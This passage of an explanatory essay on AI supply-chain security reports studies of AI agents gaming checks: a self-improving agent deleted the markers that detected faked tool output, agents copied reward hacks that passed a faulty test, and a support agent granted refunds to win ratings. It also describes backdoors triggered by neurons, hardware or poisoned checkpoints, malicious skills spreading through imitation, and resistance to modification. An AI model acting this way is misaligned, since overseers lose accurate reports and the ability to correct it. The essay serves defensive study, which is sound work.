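False alarms make scanning harder. Suppose one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 95 backdoored ones and 1,998 clean ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms would be real. A courier with plenty of models to choose from could reject every flagged model, but a company that has paid for a particular one would need a second, more careful examination.

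Another group at Microsoft showed in November 2026 that a dangerous change to a model can be very small. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that the group altered fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, in each of three openly available models. When a trigger appeared in a user's request or a tool's output, the model produced a command chosen by the attacker, which an agent would then run with its own permissions.

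In one model with 8 billion weights, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer. In recorded test sessions, the model produced the harmless test command at least 98.8 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. For the two larger models, the rate ranged from 51 to 99.5 percent depending on the setup. These figures don't measure how often a whole attack would succeed. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique.

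An ordinary test would probably not have raised suspicion. On a benchmark of agent tasks, a tampered model's score fell from 46.59 to 42.05 percent. A buyer who didn't have the original model to compare could easily think the lower score was normal. In one setup, the 8-billion-weight model produced the command in 0.14 percent of sessions that had no trigger. A firm that logged 2,000 ordinary sessions would expect to see that about three times, so monitoring a model in use might reveal tampering that a short test misses.

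Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents based on the most capable current models could find the abnormal edits in the weights. This is consistent with the undetectability theorems, because nobody designed these edits to be cryptographically hidden. A buyer with a trusted hash of the original weights can detect such edits more simply, unless the publisher made them before computing the hash.

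Two days later, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on the later stages of training, when developers turn a general language model into a coding agent. It examined poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints*, which are saved sets of weights that other developers download and build on, and found that either can let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. Developers can search a dataset for bad examples before training on it, but they may never see the data used to train a checkpoint.

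Both November studies concern hidden behaviour. The agent does its ordinary work as before, and the danger comes from particular actions that its owner did not authorise.

### The same weights on another machine

Even if a buyer tests the right file, the model may behave differently for its users. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CertiK. Its researchers ran identical weights for a version of the language model Qwen on two machines and sent both the prompt "hello Mr Andersen". On a server with an NVIDIA A100 processor, the model returned a polite greeting. On an Apple laptop, it had an agent open the Calculator app.

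The two machines treat extremely small numbers differently. The server returned the correct answer, 2⁻¹²⁹, when doubling 2⁻¹³⁰, but the laptop returned zero. This difference normally has no visible effect, but CertiK had trained the model so that it would have one.

This is another case of hidden behaviour, triggered partly by the hardware. A matching hash shows that two copies of a model are identical, but they may still act differently on different hardware. If the courier tests its travel-time model on a cloud server and then runs it on laptops at the depots, the test may be a poor guide to how the model behaves there. The sensible precaution is to repeat the tests on every combination of hardware and software that will run the model.

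### Looking for changed goals

A model with a secret loyalty may not need a trigger. It might favour one country or company whenever a question touches on that party's interests, and hide this when asked. Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 language models to measure how well auditors can find hidden tendencies like this. Each model has one of 14 implanted tendencies, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and was trained not to confess when asked directly.

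They then built an AI investigator and gave it different sets of tools to measure how much each tool helped. The most effective tools used other AI models to write many different prompts for the suspect model. This approach makes sense for finding a broad tendency, since a model that favours one country will probably show it in some conversation about trade, history or war. It would be a poor way to find a trigger as rare as a digital signature.

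Models that learned the implanted tendency from artificial documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations of the behaviour. Stronger training against confessing made the audits harder still. A dishonest contractor would have good reason to use the methods that are hardest to audit, so auditors' average success on these models probably overstates how often they would catch a deliberate attack.

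These experiments come closest, of those described here, to testing for changed goals, although some of the 14 tendencies are more like bad habits. The courier firm could use this kind of audit on a new decision module built on a language model. It could give the module thousands of varied proposals and look for a pattern, such as a preference for one supplier's software. If the module favoured that supplier only when a proposal contained a secret phrase, the audit would probably miss the preference, just as the user's accuracy test missed the sticker on the stop sign.

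## Does using several contractors make subversion harder?

Auditing the new decision module is difficult partly because the courier has nothing to compare it with. The firm could order the same module from several contractors who work separately. A dishonest contractor would then have to deliver a module that behaves like the honest ones, or the firm would notice the difference. Diverse double-compiling applies the same idea by checking one compiler with a second from elsewhere.

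Suppose the courier orders the planning module from three contractors, each corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Every night it runs all three modules on the same orders. If it adopts whatever at least two of them recommend, subversion requires at least two corrupt contractors:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If it insists that all three agree, and otherwise uses the old planner, subversion requires three:

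0.1³ = 0.001

With a single contractor, the risk would be 10 percent. The true risks with three are probably lower still, because the corrupt contractors would also have to make the same change. Under the stricter rule, however, one bad module is enough to send the firm back to its old planner, and there is a 27 percent chance that at least one contractor is corrupt.

For the chess agent, replacing one contractor who is 90 percent likely to be honest with a majority vote of three such contractors raises the expected value of hiring from 7.3 to about 7.8. The two extra contractors are together worth up to 0.5.

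Now suppose that all three contractors are honest but use the same coding tool, which has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. Each delivery still has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, but if one is corrupt, all three are corrupt in the same way. The deliveries therefore always agree, and the risk is back to 10 percent. Even if the shared tool has only a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and the contractors are independently corrupt as before, the risk under the stricter rule is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 percent, eleven times the original figure. A fourth contractor would barely reduce it.

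### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers first used separate versions of a program to protect against honest mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed. The method's promise of very high reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

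Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

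Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 cases with multiple failures. The researchers rejected the assumption of independence with 99 percent confidence.

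The students made some of the same mistakes. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and every shared fault the researchers analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students replied that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' published experiments, and that the critics had never tested for independence. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group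 had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, using 20 programs from four universities.

The argument continued. Years later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". Lyu was one of the former students.

The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggests. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed 0.07% of the time on average, and a group of three failed 0.004% of the time, about 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program. These figures suggest that voting is worthwhile, but that multiplying the programs' failure rates together would badly overestimate its benefit.

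### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

The courier's contractors would probably have AI write much of the code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

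Many of the agents made the same mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. So voting removed the errors unique to one very bad program but left the errors that several programs shared.

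Voting among versions also helps more when different models wrote them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among three solutions from different models gave 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30 percent when one model had written all three. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

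The same pattern appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If that trend continues, buying from the best suppliers will give the courier less and less variety.

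A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions, some model had the right answer but the vote did not select it.

Shared mistakes matter most to the courier if it uses AI models to review deliveries. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two reviewers both accept something false. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

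*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad deliveries and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same one is 1 percent. In one of the study's tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations would raise the chance to 4.2 and 3.3 percent, respectively. Choosing a reviewer from another family therefore helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one could easily help more.

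Larger panels have the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items. The courier also can't reliably estimate the chance of a unanimous mistake by comparing reviewers in pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems, but correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent was just 17 problems, though, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

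These measurements all concern honest mistakes rather than subversion. But the common background that makes models err alike could also expose them to the same attack. If three contractors' models were trained on the same few hundred poisoned web pages, all three contractors could deliver work containing the same backdoor, even if every one of them was honest.

### Settling a dispute between two servers

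With three contractors, majority voting fails if two are corrupt. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method called *refereed delegation*, which works as long as one contractor is honest, even if the client has very little computing power.

The client gives two servers the same program and the same input, and accepts the answer if both return the same one. If the answers differ, the client looks for the first step where their computations differ, using the same halving search that Srivastava and colleagues later used on training checkpoints. The servers send hashes of the program's *state*, meaning everything in its memory, until the search finds a single step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The client performs that step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

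Checking a run of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds of questions. An honest server can't lose, because every step it reports is correct. A dishonest server can't change its account halfway through without finding a different state with the same hash.

With more than two servers, the client can settle disputes one pair at a time. If three contractors are each corrupt with probability 0.1, the risk of subversion is then 0.001, the same as when the courier required unanimity, but a single corrupt contractor can no longer block the result.

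*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. The referee first finds the training step where two trainers diverged, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The trainers' results have to match down to the last bit, but the results of repeated training runs rarely do. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by recording how the trainer rounded close cases. Verde instead makes every type of processor do additions in the same order, which made training and running a model with a billion weights about 60 percent slower. At least two trainers also have to each do all the work, but the total computation is still less than ten times that of a single ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for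 a cryptographic proof.

Refereed delegation works only for a task with one correct answer, such as running a given training program on given data with given random numbers, or compiling given source code with a given compiler. It doesn't work for writing a faster planning module, because two honest contractors would write programs that differ from the first line, and the referee would have no disputed step to check. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a related problem, in which two competing parties, one of them honest, help a weak client judge a model the client can only query. It reports that the existing protocols don't seem to apply directly to that problem.

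Refereed delegation requires honest runs to be identical, which conflicts with the lesson of the 1986 experiment. N-version programming needs versions that differ as much as possible, so that they don't fail together. To keep honest runs identical, the servers in refereed delegation all run the same program, and with Verde they also use the same library of operations. If somebody has compromised that program or library, or poisoned the training data, every honest server will return the same subverted model and the client will see no dispute. The courier can use refereed delegation to check that its contractors carried out the plan, but it still needs another way to check the plan itself.

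### Collusion and imitation

Corrupt contractors can agree to make the same change, and comparing their work then won't reveal it unless an honest contractor also takes part. Two copies of one AI model with the same hidden tendency might make the same change without communicating.

Contractors can also become alike by copying each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents running on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the test's wrong answer for that one input.

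In one experiment by Vaid, agents worked in teams and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

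Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The result depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid measured cheating on tasks, not subversion of goals, and nobody changed the agents' weights or instructions. The effect also often didn't last. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated little more than an agent whose predecessor hadn't seen a cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the next problem.

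The study still gives reason to doubt calculations that treat contractors as independent. If three agents work separately and each cheats 4 percent of the time, all three will cheat on about 0.006 percent of tasks. If they work in turn and each copies an earlier cheat 94 percent of the time, all three will cheat on about 3.5 percent of tasks. When all three cheat, a firm that compares their work would see three matching deliveries and be reassured.

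Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. According to the paper, the strength of the effect is unclear because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

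One precaution is to keep contractors from seeing each other's work until all have delivered, as Knight and Leveson did with their students. This prevents imitation but doesn't remove what the contractors already had in common.

### Keeping the goal out of every contractor's hands

The courier could also divide the work so that no contractor works on the goal. Its own staff would write the scoring rule and store it where no delivered module can change it. One contractor would supply the planner, another the travel-time model and a third the maps.

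This reliably stops a contractor from cutting the late-parcel penalty from 20 to 10, but it doesn't stop a contractor from getting the same result another way. In the original example, the first plan had two late parcels and scored −340, and the second had none and scored −330. Suppose the travel-time model wrongly predicts that one of the two late parcels will arrive on time. The scores become −320 and −330, the same as when somebody halved the penalty, and the system picks the first plan.

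Expected utility depends on probabilities as well as utilities, so anyone who supplies the probabilities can change the decision as effectively as someone who edits the utilities. A contractor who supplies the planner can also change the decision, because the decision rule can only score the plans it receives. If the planner never proposes a good plan for one district, that district will be badly served even though the goal is intact.

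Theorists have described more extreme cases. Ring and Orseau's delusion box makes a reward-seeking agent give up its real task even though its goal is unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if part of an agent is powerful enough to pursue its own aims, it may work against the whole. Vaid's experiments show that something as small as a shared file of earlier work can change what agents do while their instructions stay the same.

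Splitting the work also makes the firm depend on more parties. The firm can survive one corrupt contractor when three do the same job, but if each does a different job, one may be enough to subvert the system. The chance that at least one of the three is corrupt is 27 percent.

The firm could combine the two approaches by duplicating the parts that matter most. It could buy three travel-time models and use the middle estimate for each journey. If two are honest and predict 24 and 27 minutes, the third can't push the result outside that range. This works even when honest models differ slightly, whereas refereed delegation requires identical answers.

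Separating the goal from the predictions has another advantage that the courier can use straight away. It can check predicted journey times against actual ones every day, but it has no similar way to check whether 20 points is the right penalty for a late parcel. If the courier keeps the goal to itself and buys only predictions, its contractors have fewer ways to do harm that it can't measure. It would still discover sabotage triggered by a rare condition only after a van had been sent to the wrong place.

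## What happens to AI agents that already take code from strangers?

The courier's staff approve each delivery before the scheduling system uses it. Some AI agents find code in a shared library, adapt it and keep the result for later jobs without a person reviewing each change. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on what happens to these agents.

### How an agent changes itself

A *self-evolving agent* is an AI agent that changes parts of itself as it works. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) require that some measure of success guides the changes, that the changes last beyond the current session, and that the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. A program that stores every conversation would not qualify, because no measure of success guides what it keeps.

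Suppose the courier asks such an agent to read delivery addresses from a customer's spreadsheet. The agent would go through four steps:

1. It searches its library for skills whose descriptions resemble the task.
2. It runs one of them, or writes a new skill using them as a model.
3. It finishes the task and saves the new skill in the library.
4. It finds that skill again when a similar task comes up.

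Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts of an agent that can change in this way: its tools (including skills), its memory of past tasks, its workflow, and sometimes the weights of its language model. Lin and colleagues group memory with the agent's standing instructions, since both are text that the model reads before it acts. They write the update after each task as

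θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here θ stands for all the changeable parts, τ for the record of what happened during the task, r for the feedback, and f for the procedure that turns these into the next version. If the agent read a stranger's skill during the task, that skill is part of τ, so the stranger has some influence over every later version. In some systems, parts of f also belong to θ, so the agent can rewrite the procedure that updates it.

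### A language model as the contractor

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test score. They started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from outside the project, wrote all the changes to the agent's code. The model's weights stayed fixed while the code around it changed.

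In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, chooses a feature to add, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then tries to fix real bugs in open-source Python programs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It starts with 10 tasks, and stronger agents go on to 60 and then 200.

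An agent with a low score is less likely to become a parent, but the system discards only agents that fail to run or can no longer edit code. Keeping low-scoring agents was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first one. Among other changes, it could edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) later reran 1,929 of the archived tests in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. A few verdicts changed, but the same agent still came first. They also report that the full system solved 100 of 200 tasks, compared with 23 of 59 when the original agent wrote every change and 14 of 60 when the system kept no archive.

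### How the system gamed its own checks

Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had not used. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the agent produced a fake log of its code passing a set of tests. The log then became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent went on as if the tests had passed.

The researchers tried to get the system to fix this itself by scoring each new agent on how well it avoided faking tool use. The agent's code placed markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model had imitated a tool's output.

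One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to find. Another agent reduced the faking somewhat without cheating but scored 1.67, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that cheated.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, because it cheated more often when it could see them. But the markers were in code the agent was allowed to edit. The researchers caught the cheat by reading the archive's record of every change. Nobody had attacked the system or tampered with Claude. For the courier, this makes paying contractors by test score risky, since even an honest supplier's model may deliver a module that defeats the test.

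### What later systems have achieved

Several later systems score higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its failures across several tasks, or studies how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, before it edits its code. Using a model with freely downloadable weights, the system improved from 68.3 to 78.3 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. An earlier method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 73.3 percent from the same starting point.

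The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 percent is a little misleading. The newer system's first agent already solved 68.3 percent, so the better model probably explains much of the difference. The two newer methods differ by only three tasks out of 60.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it is still working on a task. This leaves less time for checking between versions.

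*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent built for AI research tasks. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it does better on a separate, hidden set. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years.

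Srikanth and colleagues also measured cheating on a type of task the system had never used for selection. The agent had to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers counted it as cheating when most of the gain disappeared in real use. The rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for the last, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' agent. There were only 38 test cases, so the last agent and the engineers' agent differed by about three cases. Still, the results are some evidence that self-modification need not make cheating worse if the agent can't see the scores used for selection.

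Even so, the final agent had altered part of its own evaluation. One scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent patched it to prevent this. The repair was sensible, but an agent that can repair its own scoring can also damage it, so the owner has to read the patch to find out which it did.

### Would an agent notice malicious code?

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which wrote its own tools, other agents download theirs. Shao and colleagues tested whether such agents would notice harmful downloads. They made 371 samples by inserting malicious code into eight popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each agent received a project as text and had to decide whether to turn it into a tool for itself or refuse, which was the correct response.

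| Model | Samples refused, of 371 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 0.27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 2.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 | 4.85% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27 | 7.28% |

The agents did much better when the researchers told them to assess each project's safety and refuse anything unsafe. Qwen3's rate rose to 69.0 percent and Gemini's to 68.5 percent. Most of the failures therefore seem to have happened because the agents didn't check, which is easy to fix. The remaining failures are harder to fix. If an agent catches 69 percent of malicious projects and meets ten of them, the chance that it refuses all ten is about 2 percent, assuming its mistakes are independent. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well be better at spotting such code.

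Agents also wrote unsafe tools when no attacker was involved. In another test, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the tool it made. It then received a similar job in which a carelessly written tool would be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs of jobs, the second job went wrong 65.5 percent of the time on average. Some failures came from a flaw in the saved tool, and others happened because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

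### Copying a malicious skill without running it

An agent can take in a stranger's code just by reading the stranger's skill and imitating it, without running the skill. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a sealed test environment with fake passwords.

Each agent started with a library of 232 ordinary skills and eight malicious ones. The harmful code sat inside ordinary-looking boilerplate that agents tend to keep when they imitate a skill. The agents worked through 153 SWE-bench tasks. For each task, they could read the five skills that best matched it and write a new one. They could not run the malicious skills directly, so any infection had to come from copying.

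All six models copied the malicious code into new skills, on 20.3 to 41.8 percent of tasks depending on the model. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. Nearly every copy also ran. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest rate, still copied the malicious code on 11.1 percent of tasks when the researchers left out the boilerplate, so imitation alone is enough to spread the code.

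The 153 tasks were those where an agent would naturally write a tool. On all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8 to 25.8 percent. When the researchers rewrote the planted skills' descriptions to suit one kind of task, the highest rate rose to 86.7 percent, though that was 13 of only 15 tasks.

### When removing the original doesn't help

Wu and colleagues then ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library's entries with skills that the agents had written. In one version of the experiment, they removed all eight planted skills after the first round. Three of the six models stayed infected anyway, because they kept copying from their own earlier copies. The worst, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was writing malicious skills on 68 percent of tasks by the fifth round.

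This resembles Thompson's compiler, which kept inserting its hidden code after he had deleted that code from the source. The skills are easier to inspect because anyone can read their code, but someone has to know which skills to check.

The researchers explain the spread with the kind of model that epidemiologists use. The average number of new malicious skills that each existing one produces in a round is

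ρ = c × q × φ

where *c* is the chance that an agent copies the skill after retrieving it, *q* is how many times agents retrieve it in a round, and φ is the share of new skills that survive the turnover of the library. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and φ is 0.8. If agents retrieve each copy three times a round, ρ is 1.2 and the infection grows by a fifth each round. If they retrieve it once, ρ is 0.4 and the infection dies out.

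This helps to explain why DeepSeek's infection collapsed once the planted skills were gone, even though it had copied them most often. Its own skills were too specialised to be retrieved for later tasks, while Qwen's were general helpers that kept being retrieved. However, with the values the researchers had measured, the formula wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would survive. They think the copies crowded each other out of the search results.

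### Why the checks missed the copies

Most defences against malicious skills check what the stranger submitted. A blocklist matches the skill's name, and a signature shows who supplied it. But a copy the agent makes has a new name and a trusted author, the agent itself. In one test, a blocklist naming every planted skill caught none of the 275 copies. A provenance record that named the agent as the author would have been accurate, as TanStack's records were.

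Wu and colleagues prove a limited theorem about defences that check only submitted skills and calls to them by name. Such a defence can help by keeping a malicious skill out of the library, but once the agent has read the skill, the defence does not make copying less likely.

Tools that do read the copies were also unreliable. A standard code scanner flagged 85 percent of them, but changing one line of the harmful code cut that to 7 percent. A classifier designed to detect hidden instructions flagged 11 percent of the copies and wrongly flagged 43 percent of the agent's clean skills.

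A much simpler defence worked better. The researchers added four lines to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to distrust skills that demand copying and not to reproduce the boilerplate. The infection rate fell to at most 2.6 percent in every test except one, where a single infection among 15 tasks made it 6.7 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

A model can ignore an instruction, and another model may not follow it as well. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose a quarantine, in which an agent's new skills stay out of the searchable library until a trusted curator signs them. This stops copies of an infected skill from being copied in turn, as long as the curator doesn't approve one. The review also takes away some of the speed that made a self-evolving agent attractive.

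### How common are malicious skills?

Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones, or about one in 627. If the courier's agent installed 100 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 15 percent. The real risk could be higher, because agents don't choose at random and attackers try to make their skills attractive. The auditors may also have missed some malicious skills.

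About 3 percent of the skills in the experiment's library were malicious, compared with 0.16 percent in the audited marketplaces. But DeepSeek still copied the malicious code on 19.6 percent of tasks when only one of the library's 232 skills was malicious. The risk depends on whether the agent's search finds the malicious skill, and a well-written description can ensure that even in a large library.

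Some of the ClawHub skills stole data, which doesn't require any change to an agent's instructions. A skill that rewrote the file holding an agent's standing instructions would come closer to changing its goals. Researchers have built attacks of roughly this kind. AgentWorm, which Wu and colleagues review, spreads by taking over configuration files that agents rewrite.

Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to evolve by itself. They report that the harmful content persisted in all 40 cases, and that the agent's own security scanner blocked only one attack made through the route Hermes uses to update itself. The scanner mostly didn't cover changes the agent made on its own.

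### An agent that approves its own tools

Suppose the courier's agent writes a tool for reading addresses, writes the tests for it, and decides the tool has passed. If the agent has misunderstood the address format, the tool and the tests may both contain the mistake. If a stranger's skill has influenced the agent, it may have influenced the tests too.

Lin and colleagues consider this the most serious problem with agents that redesign themselves. An ordinary agent's weights and tools stay fixed after release, which gives a security team a stable baseline. In a fully self-evolving agent, every part can change, including the part that checks for harmful changes. The agent can then treat a guardrail that slows it down as code to improve.

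The working systems described above avoid the extreme case. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, and AIDE² cannot edit the rule that decides which rewrites to keep. Zhang and colleagues fixed the archive and the parent rule to save computing power, and suggest letting future agents change them. They also suggest exploring a permanent part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. It seems much safer to add this permanent part first.

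Even a fair test of an update doesn't settle where the agent should use it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that showing an update is useful doesn't give the agent permission to use it everywhere. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool worked as before, but it left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. The agent needed a second approval for the new use, but nothing in its design required one.

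Undoing a bad update is also harder than showing, with one successful attack, that such an update is possible, because the owner has to find every later skill, memory or rule it influenced. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair these later additions, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts evolving again. The courier could make the search easier by recording which skills the agent had read each time it wrote a new one.

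### How much of this is about goals?

Most of this evidence concerns security. In the EVOMAL experiment, the agent was still trying to fix the fault it had been given, but the code it copied also did something else. That is still subversion, but nobody gave the agent a new goal, and deleting every infected skill would have restored it to its previous state.

In experiments on memory, Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past cases and the ratings that followed, then presented a new case. In a medical example, the records showed that reassuring people had earned good ratings, so the agent advised a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Across 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models often chose what had earned good ratings over what served the customer or the firm. Without the records, none of the models did this. Telling the agents to treat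 the records only as a reference reduced the average failure rate from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

Changes to weights can have a similar effect. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had invented became less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's score for safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. No attacker had poisoned these models or given them a hidden trigger, so a scanner would have no planted behaviour to find.

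Neither experiment involved a stranger who set out to change an agent's goals. Wu and colleagues mention a close case, an attack called OEP, in which the attacker plants experiences that lead the agent to draw overly general rules. It reportedly succeeded more than 50 percent of the time. The agent writes the harmful rule itself, much as the EVOMAL agents wrote their own malicious skills.

An outsider may change an agent's behavior without planning to. In a longer simulation, Shao and colleagues had a customer service agent handle 100 rounds of requests and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved well until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it began giving refunds to earn more high ratings. The customer had sent no code, so scanning every skill would not have revealed the problem.

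## How can a system tell subversion from legitimate correction?

The customer service agent's owner would want to correct it once it started giving refunds to earn high ratings. But an agent that guards its goals well against outsiders may also guard them against its owner. Everitt and colleagues list "Resists modification" as the main risk of the realistic agent, which keeps its goal.

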